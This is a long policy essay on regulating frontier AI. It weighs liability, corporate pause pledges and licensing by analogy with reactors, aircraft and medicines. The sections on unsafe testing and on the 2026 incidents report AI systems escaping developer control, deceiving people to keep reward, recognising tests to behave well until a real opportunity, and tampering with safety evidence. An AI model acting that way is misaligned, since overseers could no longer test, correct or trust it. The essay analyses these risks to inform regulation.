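This argument supports a moratorium with a purpose, not a permanent ban. It depends on the limit being easier to reverse than the harm. That is usually true, since a legislature can repeal a statute, but Broughel is right that licensing regimes are hard to get rid of. He suggests sunset provisions that would end a regime unless there was strong evidence of its success.

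His more fundamental objection is that if society has only one chance to get its response to an existential risk right, it could waste that chance on a bad ban. A pause might increase the danger by holding back well-intentioned companies while rogue states or criminals continued. He prefers "resilience", which means letting markets make society richer and better able to cope with whatever happens.

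Broughel argues that resilience should be the default by setting out eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of activities. He finds resilience better in four of them and prevention clearly better in none. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four scenarios involve no danger and the other two have a policy goal that is out of reach. The two without danger are those where the technology is impossible or harmless. Only the remaining four scenarios involve both a real danger and a workable way to reduce it, and for all of these his table allows either approach. Wealth is also of limited use against a disaster that kills everyone.

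Broughel expected "early signs of problems" before an AI catastrophe. AI agents have since escaped their developers' control in a series of incidents in 2026. The campaigner Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The incidents can support either side. Developers can study them and improve their safeguards, which suggests that learning from accidents still works for current models. But it would stop working once a system could do something irreversible on its first attempt, and developers may not be able to tell from a minor incident how close that point is.

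Zeng and colleagues want red lines, meaning prohibitions that apply in all circumstances, as a backup to prevent disaster if a system's internal safeguards fail. For example, training a model to respect human values might not work. However, a law can only restrain people and companies, not a model that is already out of control, so a legal backup has to apply before anyone builds the dangerous system.

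Broughel accepts that very strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he would support restricting access to software that was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He differs from supporters of strict limits mainly in how likely he thinks the harm must be before a government acts.

### Liability and the largest losses

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. If liability worked perfectly, there would be less need for regulation. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

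Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed the problem mathematically. A firm spends an amount *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the total of both costs:

cost to society = x + p(x) × h

The firm's own calculation is different. It has assets worth *y*, and *q* is the probability that someone sues it after an accident. It therefore minimises:

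cost to the firm = x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the firm's assets, y. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so harm beyond that amount doesn't affect its decision.

Some illustrative figures, which are not Shavell's, show how large the gap can be. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A $0.5 billion precaution that removes the danger is clearly worth taking. But a developer worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $0.2 billion. If it considers only its own finances, it will skip the precaution.

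| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss at 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Is the precaution worthwhile? | Yes | No |

These figures hold only if someone is certain to sue. If the chance of a lawsuit is only 50%, the developer's expected loss falls to $0.1 billion. After a disaster that killed everyone, there would be no lawsuit, so liability would give the developer no reason to guard against it.

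A developer's incentive to take the precaution also depends on how much it has to lose. In this example, a developer worth more than $500 billion would take it, and some technology companies are worth more than that. Small developers have the weakest incentive, and SB 53 does little to change this because its main duties fall only on large developers.

Companies have reasons besides lawsuits to be careful. Broughel points out that they often have strong incentives to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputation. Their managers and employees would also be among the victims of a global catastrophe. But they would bear only a tiny share of the harm, while receiving a large share of the profits from taking the risk.

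Regulation is also imperfect in Shavell's model. The regulator can't observe how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard based on the average risk. As a result, safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. Shavell found that the best policy is often to combine regulation with liability. The law sets a fairly modest standard for everyone, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If firms are very unlikely to be sued, or could pay for only a small part of the harm, this threat stops working, and regulation alone is as good as the combination and better than liability alone.

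The most extreme AI risks fit the case for regulation alone, while ordinary harms from the same AI systems, such as bad medical advice, do not. But the model behind this case covers how much care firms should take, but not whether they should carry on the activity at all. It therefore supports a standard that firms must meet before they start, and gives no particular reason for a ban.

### Competition and the promises to stop

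Legal limits would matter less if companies could be relied on to stop when their models became too dangerous. Several have promised to. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes pledges by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not operate their technology safely. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. The press release accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to back up their promises, though it came out before Anthropic's delay in November.

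Anthropic's promise to pause shows how a company's pledge can weaken. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause.

A footnote in the original policy contained an escape clause, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, although it kept its existing safeguards.

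Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

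Another of Anthropic's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit reaching a threshold, because reaching one could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

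California's law would not have preserved the pledge, because it lets companies rewrite their published frameworks. Anthropic also meets its statutory duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

The July 2026 version of the policy still contains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause. The company admits that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

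How much law this problem requires depends on what each company would do if it knew the others had stopped. Some might be glad to stop too. They would mainly need a reliable way to check on each other, and conditional promises like Anthropic's could then work. Others might use the chance to get ahead. In that case, promises and inspections are not enough, and the companies will keep racing unless an authority can punish those that continue. Since no one can be sure which companies would try to get ahead, even a cautious developer has a reason not to stop first.

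Anthropic's recent training delay shows that a company can slow down voluntarily, but a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause with no fixed end. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would carry out its old pledge. They at first criticised the change but came to see it more favourably, partly because they thought it better for the company to be honest than to retain a commitment it would not follow. They also argued that if Anthropic believes competition is the problem, it should push harder for strong regulation. Amodei has since proposed legislation.

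Companies might also want rules out of self-interest. Broughel warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules, while small rivals and open-source developers often can't. Licensing worries him most because it lets the government decide who may enter the market. This is a good reason to look carefully at rules that leading companies propose, but the competitive pressure is still real.

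The argument from competition supports any kind of rule that applies to every competitor. A graded duty could qualify if a public authority set the level of risk at which everyone had to stop. It would not work if each company set its own level, because a company could then gain an advantage by choosing a more permissive one. Anthropic now thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, which would be close to licensing.

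### Systems that nobody can safely test

Most forms of regulation assume that someone can test a product before people rely on it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that this assumption fails for "long-term planning agents", AI systems that could plan over long periods far more effectively than people can.

The argument begins with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results. Suppose developers give a very capable system the goal of maximising its reward. They can withhold the reward if they dislike what the system does. A system that plans far enough ahead will take this into account, and a plan that prevents people from withholding the reward may score higher than one that leaves them in control. The system then has an incentive to deceive people and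 remove them from the process if it gets the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues think the same incentive can arise in long-term planning agents built in other ways, since human interference could disrupt many different plans.

To find out whether a system would escape human control if it could, testers need to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the test could cause the disaster, but if it is fake, the system may notice and behave well until a real one comes along. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes this dilemma. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to regulate AI agents, also warns that testing advanced agents for existential risks is itself dangerous.

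A good test result is much less informative if the system can recognise tests. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe system always passes the test. If a dangerous system passes only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.6%. But if a dangerous system can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to about 9.5%. Repeating the test won't help much if the system recognises it every time.

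Anthropic says it may not always be able to show that its AI systems won't carry out serious sabotage, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind risk assessments. Developers would then have to consider whether the systems had tampered with the evidence.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. This binding limit would apply to development because a system could cause a disaster during testing, before a limit on release took effect.

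One of the main weaknesses in the argument is that training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that the finished system will try to maximise reward. It may acquire other goals or habits, some of which may be harmless. The incentive to take control depends on what the system pursues, which researchers can't yet determine reliably. This uncertainty weakens the prediction of disaster but also makes it harder for a developer to show that a system is safe.

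Another weakness of the argument for a prohibition is that behavioural tests are not the only source of evidence. Amodei argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it to see what it is doing. If they could reliably detect deception in a model's internal workings, they would not have to give it a chance to escape, and the argument would be much weaker. But such methods would have to work on the most capable systems, which may be the hardest to understand.

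The last weakness is the difficulty of deciding where the prohibition should begin. Many useful AI agents make plans, and current models have misbehaved in ways that testers could see. The argument applies only to systems capable enough to hide their behaviour or cause irreversible harm during a test. Testing can still be informative for less capable systems. A law based on this argument would need a way to identify the dangerous level of capability before a developer reached it, but that level could be hard to find for the same reason that the systems are hard to test.

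### What a limit would cost

The simplest objection to a limit is that it would deprive people of the benefits of better AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made this case against a proposed US ban on superintelligence in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). The foundation's president, Daniel Castro, says more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He argues that AI's benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks are speculative. He wants developers and the government to continue safety research and testing while AI advances, and warns that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage.

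A ban on more advanced AI could delay medical treatments that save lives. About 60 million people die every year. If those treatments prevented 1% of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. These deaths matter as much as deaths from an AI disaster, so it would be wrong to ignore them and treat a ban as the cautious option.

This figure also gives some idea of how strong the case for a limit has to be. In the earlier example, the high estimate of the danger was ten million expected deaths a year and the low one was a thousand. A limit that removed the whole danger but led to 600,000 other deaths a year would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the high estimate had at least a 6% chance of being right. On these figures, someone who thought it had a 1% chance should oppose the limit. However, this comparison counts only the deaths in the disaster itself. If the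 disaster also ended all future progress, including in medicine, much more would be at stake.

How much society would lose from a limit also depends on the limit's scope. A ban on superintelligence would leave existing models in use, and researchers could keep looking for new ways to use them in medicine. Society would lose the extra progress that only the forbidden systems could make. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, so Castro's description of it as a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence" is fair while the pause lasts. If the regulator took several years, the loss could be considerable.

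Castro's contrast between tangible benefits and speculative risks is less fair. The benefits of today's models are tangible, but a ban on future systems wouldn't take those away. The additional benefits of superintelligence are predictions, just like its dangers, so a consistent critic would apply the same standard of evidence to both.

Amodei has a different objection. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the probability depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero, and that well-built AI could help defend people against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

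In Shavell's notation, Amodei claims that *p(x)* falls steeply as developers take more care. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask only whether AI is too dangerous to build. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of AI to avoid a danger that care could mostly remove. It might even increase the danger if it stopped careful developers but not careless ones.

However, companies may not build a technology safely even if they can. Shavell's model gives a reason to expect too little care when the possible harm is much larger than a company's assets, and Anthropic's revised policy shows how competition can weaken a promise to be careful. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wants developers to slow down and wants new laws. His view is therefore an objection to a ban, but not to binding rules in general. It also assumes that safe methods exist or soon will. He may be right, but he has a commercial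 interest in that being true, which is a good reason for someone else to check.

### Which rule each argument supports

The five arguments differ in how strict a rule they support. A risk tier is "strict" here if a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable and can enforce its decision.

| Problem | Rule it supports | Could a strict risk tier deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown probability | Licensing | Only if the developer has to prove safety in advance |
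| Irreversible harm | Licensing, or a moratorium while research continues | Only if the checks come before the dangerous step |
| Liability that is too weak | Any enforceable standard of care | Yes |
| Competition | Any rule that applies to all competitors | Yes, if companies can't choose their own thresholds |
| Systems that nobody can safely test | A ban until a reliable way to check them exists | No |

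Only the argument about testing supports a ban largely on its own. If no evidence could show that a system was safe, a regulator couldn't sensibly license it, and a duty to assess its risks would be equally useless. But this argument supports a permanent ban only if researchers will never find a reliable way to test for safety. If they might, the ban should have a way to end. It would then work much like a licensing system in which the regulator refused every application until the science improved.

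Irreversible harm could also justify a ban, but only if disaster is fairly likely or there is good reason to think that nobody can measure how likely it is. If a developer can provide good evidence that a system is safe, requiring approval in advance protects the public and lets people benefit from the system. Approval has to come before training if the training itself could be dangerous, and before release if the danger comes from users.

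A risk tier with high standards, outside checks and large penalties could deal with the problems of liability and competition without a ban or even a licence. The EU AI Act and the US state laws have some of these features, but they set no fixed level of risk at which every developer must stop. If legislators added such a level and required an independent body to confirm before release that a model was below it, the risk tier would become a form of licensing.

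## What does the licensing of reactors, aircraft and medicines suggest for AI?

In the United States, nobody may run a nuclear power station, put a new type of airliner into service or sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. People who want governments to license powerful AI often point to these industries. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* describes this as the centrepiece of his testimony. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself. The law firm Pillsbury notes that he and another witness, Gary Marcus, supported an international body like the International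 Atomic Energy Agency.

Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested that developers should need a government licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. They cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents. But they thought licensing would probably be excessive for the models of 2023, and wanted it only for AI that could cause large-scale harm.

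By May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. Some lawmakers have since argued for licensing. Senator Jeff Merkley said in September 2026 that AI needs "the equivalent of FDA [the US Food and Drug Administration] controlling new drugs", according to Merison's *Sen. Jeff Merkley calls for FDA-style federal oversight of AI safety* (2026). The same month, Representative Greg Casar, who wants developers to get approval before deploying advanced AI, criticised voluntary commitments that rest on a company's own risk tolerance. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that such an approach "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right about reactors, airliners and medicines, but companies in many other industries can sell a new product without prior approval.

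Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on the liability rules for nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare to propose safety documentation for frontier AI developers. Critics of the comparison, such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, call an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for technological stagnation (quoted in AI Now Institute, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024).

### Reactors

A US company traditionally needs a construction permit to build a nuclear power station and then an operating licence to run it. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for both together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the design, the site and the emergency plans, with advice from an independent committee of experts.

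The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, explains how regulators worked without a numerical safety standard. In 1956 the NRC's predecessor told Congress that safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making those accidents very unlikely, and containing the material if one happened. Engineers could not yet calculate how likely an accident was, so they made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection. They had no method for calculating the overall risk from an ordinary reactor until 1975, when dozens of US reactors were already running.

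Officials and advisers had begun to suggest numerical targets by then. In 1973 the regulator's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the question urgent, and the following year the advisory committee produced a trial set of goals. For each kind of risk, the committee gave an upper limit, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower level to aim for. One comparison was with coal-fired plants, whose pollution would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to rare accidents that would kill many people at once.

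The NRC adopted its final safety goals in 1986. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal works out as:

1/2,000 × 0.1% = 1 in 2 million a year

Engineers more often use core-damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that badly damage the reactor's fuel. The usual target is one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, that means one a century on average, though most would release little radiation if the containment worked. The advisory committee had proposed the same figure as its goal for large-scale fuel melting. It doubted that anyone could convincingly demonstrate a much lower rate, because earthquakes, sabotage or several failures at once could cause an accident. It therefore also proposed a separate limit on how often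 a melted core could lead to a large release of radiation.

Officials use these figures to help judge which safety improvements are worth requiring, not to decide whether a reactor gets a licence. The binding limit is the rule that nobody may operate a reactor without a licence. When the NRC's staff proposed changes to the policy in 2000, the NRC told them to state in it that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. It also refused to make preventing severe core damage a separate safety goal.

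The US government licensed the country's first generation of nuclear reactors on engineering judgement and large safety margins, without requiring operators to prove a low probability of failure. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, overlooks this history. It argues that regulators should demand proof of safety even if AI developers do not yet know how to provide it, and cites nuclear power as a precedent because operators "must prove extraordinarily low failure probabilities before operation". The early reactors support licensing AI before anyone can calculate its risks, but they give less support to requiring a numerical proof from the start.

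Nuclear power is also the usual example of how strict regulation can raise costs. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that US reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating commercially in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $14 billion. Regulation was only part of the reason. Vogtle received its licence in 2012, before most of the overruns, and then suffered from construction mistakes and the bankruptcy of its main contractor. In the 1970s and 1980s, however, new safety rules often forced builders to change half-finished plants. If the extra costs led utilities to burn coal instead, some of those rules may have caused deaths from air pollution.

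### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer has to show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the airworthiness rules. Certifying a new type typically takes five to nine years. The manufacturer then needs approval for its production system, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Certification is only one layer of control. As an essay in Lawfare points out, there are also rules about who can fly an aircraft, how airlines maintain it and where it can land.

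For large airliners, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this number from experience. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do at least as well, and assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind:

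1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

No manufacturer could confirm this by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each in the air for ten hours a day, would take about 274 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead install backup systems and calculate the chance that all of them fail. If two independent systems each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation badly understates the risk if the same fault can disable both.

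Software often has this problem, since every copy contains the same mistakes. Aviation regulators therefore require detailed specifications, reviews and tests of the code, with a more rigorous process for programs whose failure would do more harm. They do not ask for the probability that a program contains a fatal error. This approach is a closer precedent for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure, but it depends on engineers specifying what each part of a program should do, which they cannot do for the billions of learned numbers inside a frontier model.

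Airline passengers' risk of death per flight worldwide fell 39-fold between 1968–77 and 2018–22, from about one in 350,000 to one in 13.7 million, according to a 2024 calculation by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. Certification is part of the reason, along with better engines, pilot training, air traffic control and the careful investigation of accidents.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed the software to act on a single sensor at a time and assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, a practice US law had allowed for decades. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived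 the FAA about the software.

The MAX was also a modified version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, so Boeing could amend the existing type certificate instead of certifying the whole design from the beginning. It had strong commercial reasons to present the changes as minor, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive pilot training. AI developers would have a similar incentive if a small update to an approved model needed less scrutiny than a new model.

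After the crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation. Supporters of AI licensing can say that aviation became far safer despite the MAX, and that regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash. But the disaster shows that a legal requirement for approval gives little protection if the company supplies the evidence, employs many of the people who check it and can mislead the rest.

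### Medicines

US drug regulation grew mainly in response to disasters. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, traces its history. A 1906 act banned interstate trade in contaminated or mislabelled drugs but did not require testing. In 1937 a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set period, they could sell it.

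The FDA used its powers under this law to keep thalidomide off the US market. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the drug caused about 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths elsewhere and left 20,000 children with deformities. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law again. Companies now had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked and wait for the FDA to approve it, whereas before they could sell a drug if the FDA did not object.

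A company normally tests a new drug on animals and then needs the FDA's clearance to test it on people. Phase 1 trials usually test safety and dosage in fewer than 100 people over several months. Phase 2 trials study whether the drug works and what side effects it has, in up to several hundred patients for as long as two years. Phase 3 trials involve up to 3,000 people over one to four years. The FDA then reviews the data and may inspect the company's records. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, which suggests that developers' early confidence is a poor guide to whether a drug will succeed.

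Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, at a 95% confidence level. That rate would mean 10,000 cases among 10 million patients. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports of side effects after approval, and can seek a recall. The AI Now Institute found that once a product is on sale, the agency has considerably less power and a considerably weaker record of using it successfully.

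In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman started a long dispute about the drawbacks of this system. He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 40 before the 1962 law to about 16 afterwards. He argued that patients lost far more from missing or delayed medicines than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and estimated that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on their drug spending. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962, that many of the missing drugs would have added little, and that fewer new drugs were introduced in other countries too.

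Any licensing agency could have the bias that Peltzman described. Officials get the blame when the FDA approves a dangerous drug, because the victims are identifiable, but people who die because it delayed a good drug usually never know that the drug could have saved them. An AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious. But more caution might be justified for AI, because a drug mostly harms the people who take it, who also get the benefits, while an AI disaster could kill people who never used the system.

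### A fixed gate with graded judgement behind it

Licensing in all three industries combines a binding limit with risk-based regulation. Companies cannot proceed without approval, but regulators require more evidence when the danger is greater. Aviation regulators allow minor failures to happen much more often than catastrophic ones. The FDA divides medical devices into three classes and reserves its most demanding review for the highest-risk class, while many simple devices need no review before sale.

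| | Reactors | Aircraft | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before the final approval | Construction permit | Experimental certificate for test flights | Clearance for human trials |
| Final approval | Operating licence | Type certificate for the design | Approval to market the drug |
| What the law requires | Adequate protection of the public | Compliance with airworthiness rules | Substantial evidence that the drug is safe and works |
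| Numerical target | Core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years | Each catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours | None in general, since officials weigh benefits against risks |

The combination has a weak point, because somebody has to decide how dangerous a product or a fault is. Boeing underestimated what a software malfunction could do, so the software received less scrutiny than it needed. The FDA has a faster route for devices that resemble ones already on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how, over several generations of comparison, devices can become very different from the original that the agency approved. An AI law that exempted models "similar" to approved ones would need to guard against both problems.

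### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Reactor engineers could plan for a worst case before they could calculate its probability, because they knew how much radioactive material the core contained and the limited number of ways it could escape. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a frontier model could cause harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar point by comparing general-purpose models with software that dispenses drugs. The FDA can approve this software in advance, despite its many uses, because experts agree on where the risks begin and how they spread. Experts have not reached agreement on either question for general-purpose models.

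In this respect AI is more like medicine, where regulators have often approved drugs that nobody fully understood. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works. The evidence that it helps comes from trials. But a drug has the same effects whether or not a patient is in a trial, whereas an advanced model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

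A pill stays the same after approval, but developers frequently modify AI models, and customers can train them further or connect them to new tools. The FDA already faces this problem with medical software. It lets a company submit a plan for future changes, and changes within the plan do not need new approval, though a new use does. Such plans could work for routine updates to a frontier model, but some changes, such as giving the model control of a computer, can make it much more dangerous without altering the model.

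Speed is a related difficulty. Leading developers release new models several times a year, while a single Phase 3 drug trial can last four years. A review that long would in effect be a moratorium on new models. An AI regulator would probably have to rely on tests that take weeks, and accept weaker evidence than the FDA does.

Medicines have a purpose that researchers can test. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the hypothetical example of software that guides a needle into a vein, which the developer tests on 750 patients across 15 sites, aiming for 98% accuracy. A frontier model has no single purpose, so no equivalent trial could show that it works or is safe. Regulators could still ask narrower questions, such as whether the model helps a novice make a biological weapon or can copy itself to another computer. A licence based on such tests would cover only the dangers that someone had thought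 to test for.

The AI Now Institute argues that regulators should also ask for evidence of benefits. It says AI policy has focused on safety and largely accepted companies' claims about usefulness, although weighing risks against benefits requires evidence of both. This requirement is sensible for a tool that a hospital or school wants to buy, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. The benefits would also be irrelevant if the model posed a large enough danger to everyone.

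Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard came from millions of hours of flying, and AI has no comparable record of serious accidents. But regulators of reactors and medicines also began with little data, and licensing helped produce more. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the AI Now Institute's project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees reducing uncertainty about the risks as arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. Licensing is a powerful way to do this because a company that withholds information cannot sell its product. Compulsory reporting would also produce information and would cost companies less, but it would give them less reason to research questions whose answers they might not like.

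The largest difference is that copying an AI model costs almost nothing. In 2019 regulators could ground nearly 400 aircraft because they knew where the planes were. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is even easier to withdraw, and the developer can correct a fault for every user at once. But if the developer publishes the model's files or someone steals them, no recall can retrieve all the copies. An AI regulator would then be unable to correct a mistake after approval, which the FDA can do only to a limited extent for drugs.

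Anderljung and colleagues give this as a reason to license development as well as release. They add that companies often use models internally, or test them on small groups, long before a public launch. Their precedents include experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and a US programme that requires laboratories to register before they handle certain dangerous germs and toxins. Permits for building reactors and for testing drugs on people are further examples. Requiring permission at the research stage would therefore not be new. In those cases, though, officials can usually describe the physical danger in advance, while an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

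### Approving models or products

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute both studied the FDA but reached different conclusions about what an AI regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends requiring approval for the general-purpose model itself, because this is the most obvious point at which risks can spread. For some high-risk uses, it also wants the finished product to need approval. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods work best for finished products, where testers know what a system is for and who will use it. It doubts that anyone could identify every possible harm from the underlying models in advance, and suggests that the rules protecting the financial system from chain reactions may be a better guide for regulating them.

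The AI Now Institute took no position on whether the United States needs an AI agency. Many of the people it consulted said the country does not need an "FDA for AI", at least not in that exact form.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's paper, an approval gate works best after a risk has become identifiable but before it can spread. This principle helps settle part of the disagreement. A flaw that makes a hospital tool misdiagnose patients may become visible only when someone builds the tool, so the check should be on the product. The ability to help with a biological weapon comes from the model and spreads when the developer releases it, so checking each finished product would be too late. If the danger is that the model could be stolen or escape, the check has to come before training or internal use.

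Regulators already approve some AI products. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approving frontier models in advance, notes that the FDA had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. FDA reviewers' experience is useful, but they mostly assessed narrow programs, such as ones that look for a particular disease in a scan.

### What a licensing agency would need

The AI Now Institute attributes much of the FDA's power to its control over market access. Large technology companies can treat a fine as an ordinary business expense, but a drug company that cannot sell its drug loses its whole investment. Doctors and insurers can also refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved too easily, a second check that has few equivalents in AI so far.

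An agency also needs enough people to read what companies submit. The FDA had about 18,000 employees in 2022 and a budget of $8 billion in 2023, although it also regulates food and many other products. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff and £140 million in revenue, while its nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and £90 million. An agency for frontier AI would oversee far fewer companies, perhaps five to ten in the United States by the Carnegie Endowment's count. Its main problem would probably be hiring experts, because those companies could pay them much more.

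The two institutes agree that regulated companies could gain too much influence, but they disagree about industry fees. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends compulsory fees to give a regulator enough resources. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that such fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, and objects that the agency negotiates with companies over how to spend the money and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. A fixed levy that companies could not negotiate would reduce this problem. Regulating AI also creates its own conflict of interest, since a regulator might have to test models on cloud computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

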